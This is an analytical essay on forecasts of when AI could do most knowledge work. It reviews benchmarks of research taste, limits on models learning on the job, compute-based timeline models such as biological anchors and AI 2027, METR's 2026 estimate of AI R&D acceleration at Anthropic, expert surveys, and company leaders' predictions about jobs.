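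*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because they could discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. A LessWrong commenter also objects that Fable seems to have used very few tokens and had no web search.

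In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on specific approaches. The low scores don't prove that the models have bad judgment, because an idea better than anything people published would count as a miss.

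When a quick score is available, a model can already choose experiments better than experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data. The tested model only proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate coding agent carries out the experiments in every run, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

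Efficiency here means how little computing a participant needs to reach a given score, so a model that needs 20 hours on a graphics chip where an expert needs 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

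Few managers have anything like TasteVal's scoring program, which usually runs in less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore withheld the score from the models on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although those experts had been able to see their scores. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. If withholding the score does halve efficiency, and models improve as fast without a score as with one, the loss equals three months of progress.

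The models had other weaknesses that more computing might not fix. The best experts measured how much the results of identical runs varied and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this is little evidence that models are less inventive than people. A more important limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can decide what the task should be.

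Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He cites a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which both experts and models have scored. The models' scores have been getting closer to the experts' and will match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI, however, warns that the speedup it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to such work.

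Todd has good evidence that models are improving at evaluating arguments. It's weaker evidence that they will soon be good at choosing a laboratory's next project, because agreeing with experts is less useful when the experts often choose badly.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that language models lack human workers' ability to improve with experience. He thinks people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements, whereas a model is no better after months of feedback.

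He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student leaves after making one mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next, who has never touched a saxophone. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became.

Using a model doesn't change its parameters. A manager's correction is added to the text the model is working from and has no effect once that text is gone. Developers have tried several ways to make corrections last.

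The most direct way to let an AI agent use its earlier work and feedback is to keep all of it in the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. Someone who reads and writes 10,000 words each workday would fill it in 15 weeks, and the agent would have to process all that text again for each new task, unless the developer stored some of the calculation.

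An agent can also write notes for itself, such as "this client wants figures in euros", which its software loads at the start of the next task. Notes are easy to make, and a manager can read and correct them. But the agent has to recognize what is worth noting, and a skill such as knowing when a paragraph has gone on too long is hard to write down. Memory systems store more material and search it for whatever seems relevant, so they also depend on the agent recognizing that an old case resembles the new one.

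Continued training is closest to how a person learns, because it changes the model's parameters. But a single correction is very little to train on, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on one kind of work can damage performance on another. A company would also need its own version of the model, or would have to let the developer mix its corrections with other customers'.

The results from 2026 are mixed and mostly indirect. In Epoch AI's trials on its own work, neither repeated comments on an article nor many examples of the house style brought Claude models up to standard. Agents have improved at using results within a single long run. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 of the 40 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Some of that gain may come from better first ideas about what to try late in a run, and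 a run lasts at most five days.

A test of whether agents learn from correction would give one agent and one new employee the same manager for six months, and compare how often each repeated a mistake the manager had already corrected. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's October test can't measure this because they evaluate single deliverables. The value of experience is clearer, since the people who maintained METR's code fixed it at least five times as fast as outside contractors. Part of that advantage may come from information an agent could read in a few minutes, and part from skills that only practice provides.

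*Agent economics* goes further, claiming that a longer half-life requires a breakthrough in continual learning, which it says some people expect to take 5 to 20 years. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of METR's horizons since early 2025, which developers achieved mainly by releasing better models. Those releases also partly substitute for learning on the job. If a developer trains its next model on corrections from thousands of offices, every user benefits, although the improvement arrives months later and leaves out what matters in only one office.

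Dwarkesh Patel is therefore right about how the models work, but it's unclear how much the limitation reduces their usefulness as workers. It probably matters least in tax preparation, where the rules are public and much the same for every client, and most for a manager's assistant, whose job is to follow one person's preferences.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. The economist David Autor used this in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer has to state every rule that a conventional program follows. Computers did a lot of bookkeepers' work because bookkeepers could state the rules for it, but people kept tasks such as writing a persuasive paragraph or thinking of a hypothesis, two of Autor's examples, because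 nobody can state the rules for those.

Machine learning weakens the argument because a model learns from examples of good work and does not need an explanation of how to do it. Autor discussed this possibility himself, though he found the results uneven at the time. Language models have since learned to write persuasive paragraphs from examples of human writing, without anyone explaining how.

Law also depends heavily on judgment that lawyers find hard to put into rules. Todd cites a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 could not complete any of them, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. That is fast progress, but the newer model still failed most of the tasks. In finance, Todd quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, Griffin described agents that did in hours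 or days what had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

Kelly and colleagues' results still partly fit Autor's pattern. People can explain the steps of a logical deduction, but they can't explain how they see that one key lies on top of another. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest kinds of question for people and the hardest for models. The researchers had written the questions to make models fail, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

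Knowledge can also be missing from the data altogether. A model may learn a lawyer's taste from her edits, but there is no record of what she remembers about a client's reaction at lunch. It can't learn this from other lawyers' edits, however many it sees, but it could if she told it or if it attended the meetings, as a new colleague would. The rest of the tacit-knowledge argument is mostly a problem of access, and employers could solve part of it by recording more, though this would reduce their employees' privacy.

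### Learning from few examples

Models need far more data than people do. This is the best-established of these differences, but the weakest reason to doubt that models can do knowledge work. A training run of GPT-6 Astra's size requires roughly 200,000 times as many words as a person hears by the age of 20. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the model also learns medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages, and no 20-year-old knows all of these.

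A developer has to go through this inefficient training only once, because it can then copy the model as often as it likes, whereas an accounting firm has to train every new accountant separately. Pretraining also reduces how much data a model needs for each new task. A few examples in a prompt are often enough to show it the format of a report, and V-JEPA 2 needed few robot recordings because it had already learned from video.

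The inefficiency still matters for work that produces few examples, but tax preparation produces many. Suppose a pretrained model needs 1,000 times as many examples of a job as a person does. If an accountant becomes competent after 200 tax returns, the model would need 200,000. Americans file more than 150 million individual returns a year, though privacy law might keep a developer from using them.

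Todd suggests that AI could help researchers discover a much more efficient learning algorithm in as little as a year, because they can test new algorithms quickly. This is possible, but TasteVal's submissions contained no invented components, so they give no particular reason to expect it so soon. Without such a discovery, research management would remain hard for AI to learn. A manager might learn to choose projects well from 40 decisions over ten years. At the same ratio of 1,000 to one, a model would need 40,000 decisions, or ten years of them from 1,000 laboratories, along with a record of how each project turned out.

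## Forecasts from models of AI progress

METR's trend gives dates only for software tasks. To estimate when AI could do nearly all knowledge work, forecasters build models that relate AI's ability to quantities they can project, such as how much computing power a company will be able to buy.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known of these models in 2020, while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates when somebody could afford to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. A system with general knowledge-worker ability would probably have that much impact.

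Nobody knew how much compute such a system would take, so Cotra used biology as a guide. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of experience takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, which she made by assuming a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and estimating how much training it would need.

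A simplified version of her calculation goes as follows. Suppose the training run takes 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020. The other inputs are close to Cotra's:

- A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and twice as much every 2.5 years.
- The largest training budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years.
- Better methods halve the compute required every 2.5 years.

In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Methods have improved fourfold in five years, so this is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. The requirement is still about 60 million times larger, a gap of 26 doublings. Cheaper computing and better methods each add 0.4 doublings a year and larger budgets add 0.5, so the gap closes after 20 years, in 2045. Cotra's own median was around 2050, partly because she used a wide range of requirements and expected budgets to grow more slowly later.

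| Change to one input | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Budgets double every year | 2039 |
| Methods halve the compute required every 8 months | 2033 |
| The requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP | 2032 |

Cotra's projection of training compute was very good, since Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025. But methods improved much faster than she assumed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Using that rate in Cotra's calculation brings the forecast date forward by more than a decade.

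In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because an AI that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest, and programming gives a model quick feedback to learn from. In a 2023 discussion with other forecasters, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that one can't be used to estimate how much the other needs. A similar comparison by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 had pointed to about 2010. The width of Cotra's range supports Yudkowsky's objection. In the simplified calculation, each factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by 2.6 years, so going from the lifetime figure to the evolutionary one moves it by more than 40 years. GPT-6 Astra has since ruled out the bottom of the range, since it used nearly a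 thousand times the lifetime figure in training and still falls well short of general knowledge-worker ability.

A compute threshold also leaves out everything else a system needs, such as enough tasks that can be scored.

### How automating some tasks speeds up the rest

Cotra's simplified calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to AI progress. Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, included it in his 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The report estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

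Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take the same time, and none can replace another. If AI does five of them at almost no cost, the researchers can spend all their time on the other five and finish twice as many projects. With nine tasks automated, they finish ten times as many. The extra research produces better chips and training methods, which help automate more tasks. But people limit the pace until the last task is automated.

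After that, the result depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research done per month. The time for one doubling, compared with the one before, is then

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and if r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer. Starting from a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold improvement takes about three years if r is 1.2 and twelve if it is 0.8. Researchers estimate r from a few kinds of software whose history they can measure, and the estimates are not precise enough to rule out either value.

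Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) extends this loop to the whole economy. Investors divide output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. More compute and better software automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. Investors in GATE foresee this and plan optimally, so they spend far more on AI than real investors do. Real investors may be too cautious, or they may be right to doubt the returns assumed in the model.

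Both models need an estimate of the compute at which AI can do every task, and a curve for how the share of automated tasks rises as compute approaches that level. Davidson based much of his starting point on Cotra's biological estimates. The economics is more sophisticated than hers, but the compute requirement, which matters most, is no better known.

### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

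A newer group of models starts from recent measurements of AI doing programming and research. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later.

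In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. In February 2026, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Their organization, the AI Futures Project, now uses a model with three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Finally, automated research produces better automated researchers, as in Davidson's loop. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

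The model originally dated this milestone from METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that, in one quarter, Kokotajlo shortened the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. With ten doublings still to go, the first change brings the milestone forward by 15 months, and the second by about six more. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group had also added new models and a newer version of METR's data.

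By August, the forecasters had become unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, using the doubling time of the speed-up minus one. If engineers now work twice as fast with AI and the speed-up minus one doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after a year and 17 times as fast after two. This measure is closer to what the forecasters want to predict, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

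### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the yearly gain on this index rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

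| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The lower result with all developers included might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

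Readers can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models.

There is some reason to think the redacted evidence is no weaker than the published evidence. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that one indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

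METR's published figures cover only well-specified tasks. Even in AI research, people still do the most important parts. METR said publicly that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts on its own. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers saw signs that AI soon might.

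### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast.

That would require an enormous increase in researchers' productivity. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so for overall progress to double, training methods have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. One model that forecasters use for this, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is

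progress in methods ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast through labor alone, AI would have to multiply labor by 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. Cotra uses a similar formula but also accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which brings her estimate to around 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplies their own work by up to 12.

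Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's conclusion but now thinks the calculation leaves out research compute. METR ruled out training compute, but not the compute researchers use for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If research compute also doubled relative to its trend, the formula would need a threefold increase in labor rather than a 5.3-fold one. Allowing for such growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, according to Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

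Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also doubts the staff polls. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, but he expects the true figure to be higher because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

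Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, offers a figure in between. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he calculates from this that researchers were more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

The acceleration looks real, but the 80% figure is much weaker evidence. The cause of the acceleration matters greatly to the forecasts, because an acceleration due to AI can lead to further acceleration, while one due to extra chips lasts only as long as a company can keep buying more.

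### The update of November 10

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their definition requires it to beat top experts at virtually every task, a higher bar than general knowledge-worker ability.

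| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company. The full model's date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

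The evidence surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A forecaster who trusted that estimate should have kept some of the earlier doubt. If METR's findings were ten times as likely to appear with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one, the probability should rise from 4% to about 29%, and METR's guess would still most likely be too high.

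Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong. That is reasonable, since the model was rough, and they acknowledge that they could not determine what had gone wrong. But the February 2027 date comes from the few runs of the same model that happened to match METR's estimate, so it doesn't deserve much weight until they know why the other runs didn't match.

Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's result, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

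Tadepalli's most important objection for knowledge work concerns what happens after AI research is automated. In the AI Futures Model, automated researchers then do more research until they develop AI that can do every white-collar job. People who expect slower progress think developers would first have to collect data and feedback from other occupations. METR's assessment contains no evidence either way. A superhuman researcher might work around the shortage of data, but it would still have to wait for results that take years to appear.

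### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. They argue that progress in AI research does not determine when those effects arrive, because inventing new methods, building useful products and getting people and organizations to adopt them each happen at their own pace. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because replacing the steam engine helped little until owners rearranged the whole building.

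They also doubt that benchmark scores measure what employers need. Passing the bar exam is weak evidence of how useful a system would be to a law firm, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They expect that where mistakes are serious, companies will adopt AI only as fast as they can establish that it is safe, and people will move into specifying and supervising its work.

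Narayanan and Kapoor offer no equation and few dates, so their view is harder to test than the AI Futures Model. Slow adoption is also compatible with very rapid gains in ability. If AI could do all knowledge work in 2028 but employers took until 2050 to use it fully, both the AI Futures forecasters' view of ability and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of displacement would be right.

The comparison with factories is weaker for an AI that can replace a remote worker. An electric motor was of little use in a building designed for steam, but a company would need to reorganize much less to use an AI that reads the same emails and uses the same software as an employee. No AI system can yet reliably replace a remote worker, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly ask critics to show one that can before assuming it will be easy to adopt.

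In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, published later in 2025, they explained that "normal" didn't mean trivial or predictable, and that releasing a model doesn't mean people will use it well. That November, they and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do essentially everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They still disagreed about how soon anybody would build one.

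## Forecasts from experts and company leaders, and how earlier ones turned out

People who know the field give dates from 2027 to 2116 for when AI could do all human work. Much of that range comes from how the question is worded.

### One milestone, two dates

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

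The dates for all tasks and all occupations should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, and both questions told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The gap also appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Their even-chance date for all occupations was 122 years away, much later than their date for all tasks.

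Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions. The request to name a job that would be automated late seems a plausible cause, because it makes people think of obstacles. People most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

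A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents estimated the probability for each of several years, while the other half estimated the year for each of several probabilities. On the question about all tasks, the first group put the even-chance date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

The date of 2116 is even less reliable. The listed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a date 93 years away depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to each person's answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining these curves both require judgment.

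Opinions can also change quickly. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey is good evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress, but it is not a reliable guide to the year in which AI might reach that point.

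### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). In April and May 2026, it asked about AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This question is closer to general knowledge-worker ability than the questions about all human work, though its standard is higher than competence.

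According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median date for this was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' median to around 2057, roughly 30 years later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect something similar.

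The same survey contains a reason to doubt the later dates. METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts could be underestimating the pace of progress in software and still be right about the rest of knowledge work, but I would not be surprised if their next median date is earlier.

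Some of the institute's percentages are also easy to mistake for probabilities. In an earlier round, it asked what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, and at first it reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" may be certain that most will choose something else. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

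On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have estimated when somebody will announce the first general AI system. In late October 2026 their median was November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The definition includes robotic skills, so an AI could do all desk work without meeting it. The median was April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and it moved to 2033 that autumn before returning to 2030.

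Metaculus also collects forecasts of US employment, in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. The table gives the median forecasts on December 5, 2026, as changes from 2025.

| Workers | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half of the probability, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US workers | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
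| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| General managers | −3.2% | −4.6% | −18.0% to +8.0% |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with others on the same site. On another Metaculus question, about the share of Americans who will have a job five years after general AI arrives, the median forecast is 39.7%, about a third below today's level. If general AI has an even chance of arriving by November 2030, there should be roughly a one-in-four chance of employment falling that far by the end of 2035. But in the employment forecast, even a fall of 11% or more has only a one-in-four chance. Just 28 people answered the question about jobs after general AI, so their views may be unusual. Forecasters may also be predicting when general AI will arrive without working out what it would do to jobs.

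One forecaster quoted on the Metaculus hub expects displacement to take years because new companies built around AI will have to grow before they can replace older ones. The forecaster notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, even though technology had already made the job largely obsolete. Economists also expect a limited effect. HCAMag reports on a survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals and others, which found that rapid AI progress could lead about 10 million Americans, around 6% of the labor force, to leave it by 2050.

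### What company leaders have predicted

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That period ends between February and August 2027.

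He was talking about tasks, although Fortune (2026) presented the prediction as a deadline for law and business graduates. Even for tasks, whether the prediction comes true will depend on the test. AI had already matched or beaten professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks that month, but in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any of its tasks. "Fully automated" also suggests that employers will use the systems without anyone checking the work, which is a much stronger claim than human-level performance.

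Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Two months later he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. That warning covers only entry-level jobs and runs until May 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first full report on a survey of experts, found that their forecasts fell far short of such warnings.

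Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In October he set a narrower target of a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to TechCrunch.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei's 90% prediction and Altman's prediction about agents as misses. The second verdict is a little harsh, since Altman used the word "may". The site has settled only five of its 11 forecasts, and its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general because it collects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

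All three men lead businesses that gain customers and investment if people believe their forecasts. Microsoft sells the Copilot work assistant and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. But company leaders also see unreleased models before anyone else, so their forecasts are informative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". By that rule, AI would take over most of the tasks in Suleyman's forecast between 2027 and 2030. However, the rule comes mostly from predictions about what AI can do, and may allow too little delay for predictions about office work.

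Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the forecast can't be proved wrong. Benaich does grade his own predictions. Of his ten for the previous year, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### Old forecasts about jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With other researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a program on those labels and used it to rate 702 occupations from their descriptions in the O*NET database. The program put the probability of automation at 94% for accountants and 3.5% for lawyers.

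The 47% was an estimate of what machines could do, over a period of up to two decades that ends in 2033. Many people read it as a forecast of job losses, which looks badly wrong so far because US employment has grown. Frey and Osborne's ranking has aged poorly in at least one respect. It put lawyers at low risk, but language models now do fairly well at reading and drafting documents, a large part of a lawyer's work. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), AI and robotics experts labeled the same 70 occupations and judged fewer of them to be at risk than non-experts did.

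In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures that AI Forecast Ledger cites, and there is still a shortage. Hinton's main mistake was to treat reading images as the whole job, when radiologists also talk to doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis.

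The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite bet the same year. His *This AI boom will also bust* compares deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an invention can't do much for the economy if most of the value of pipes comes from many small uses. Hanson thought that few companies had enough good data to benefit from the new methods, and that most would gain more from simple statistics.

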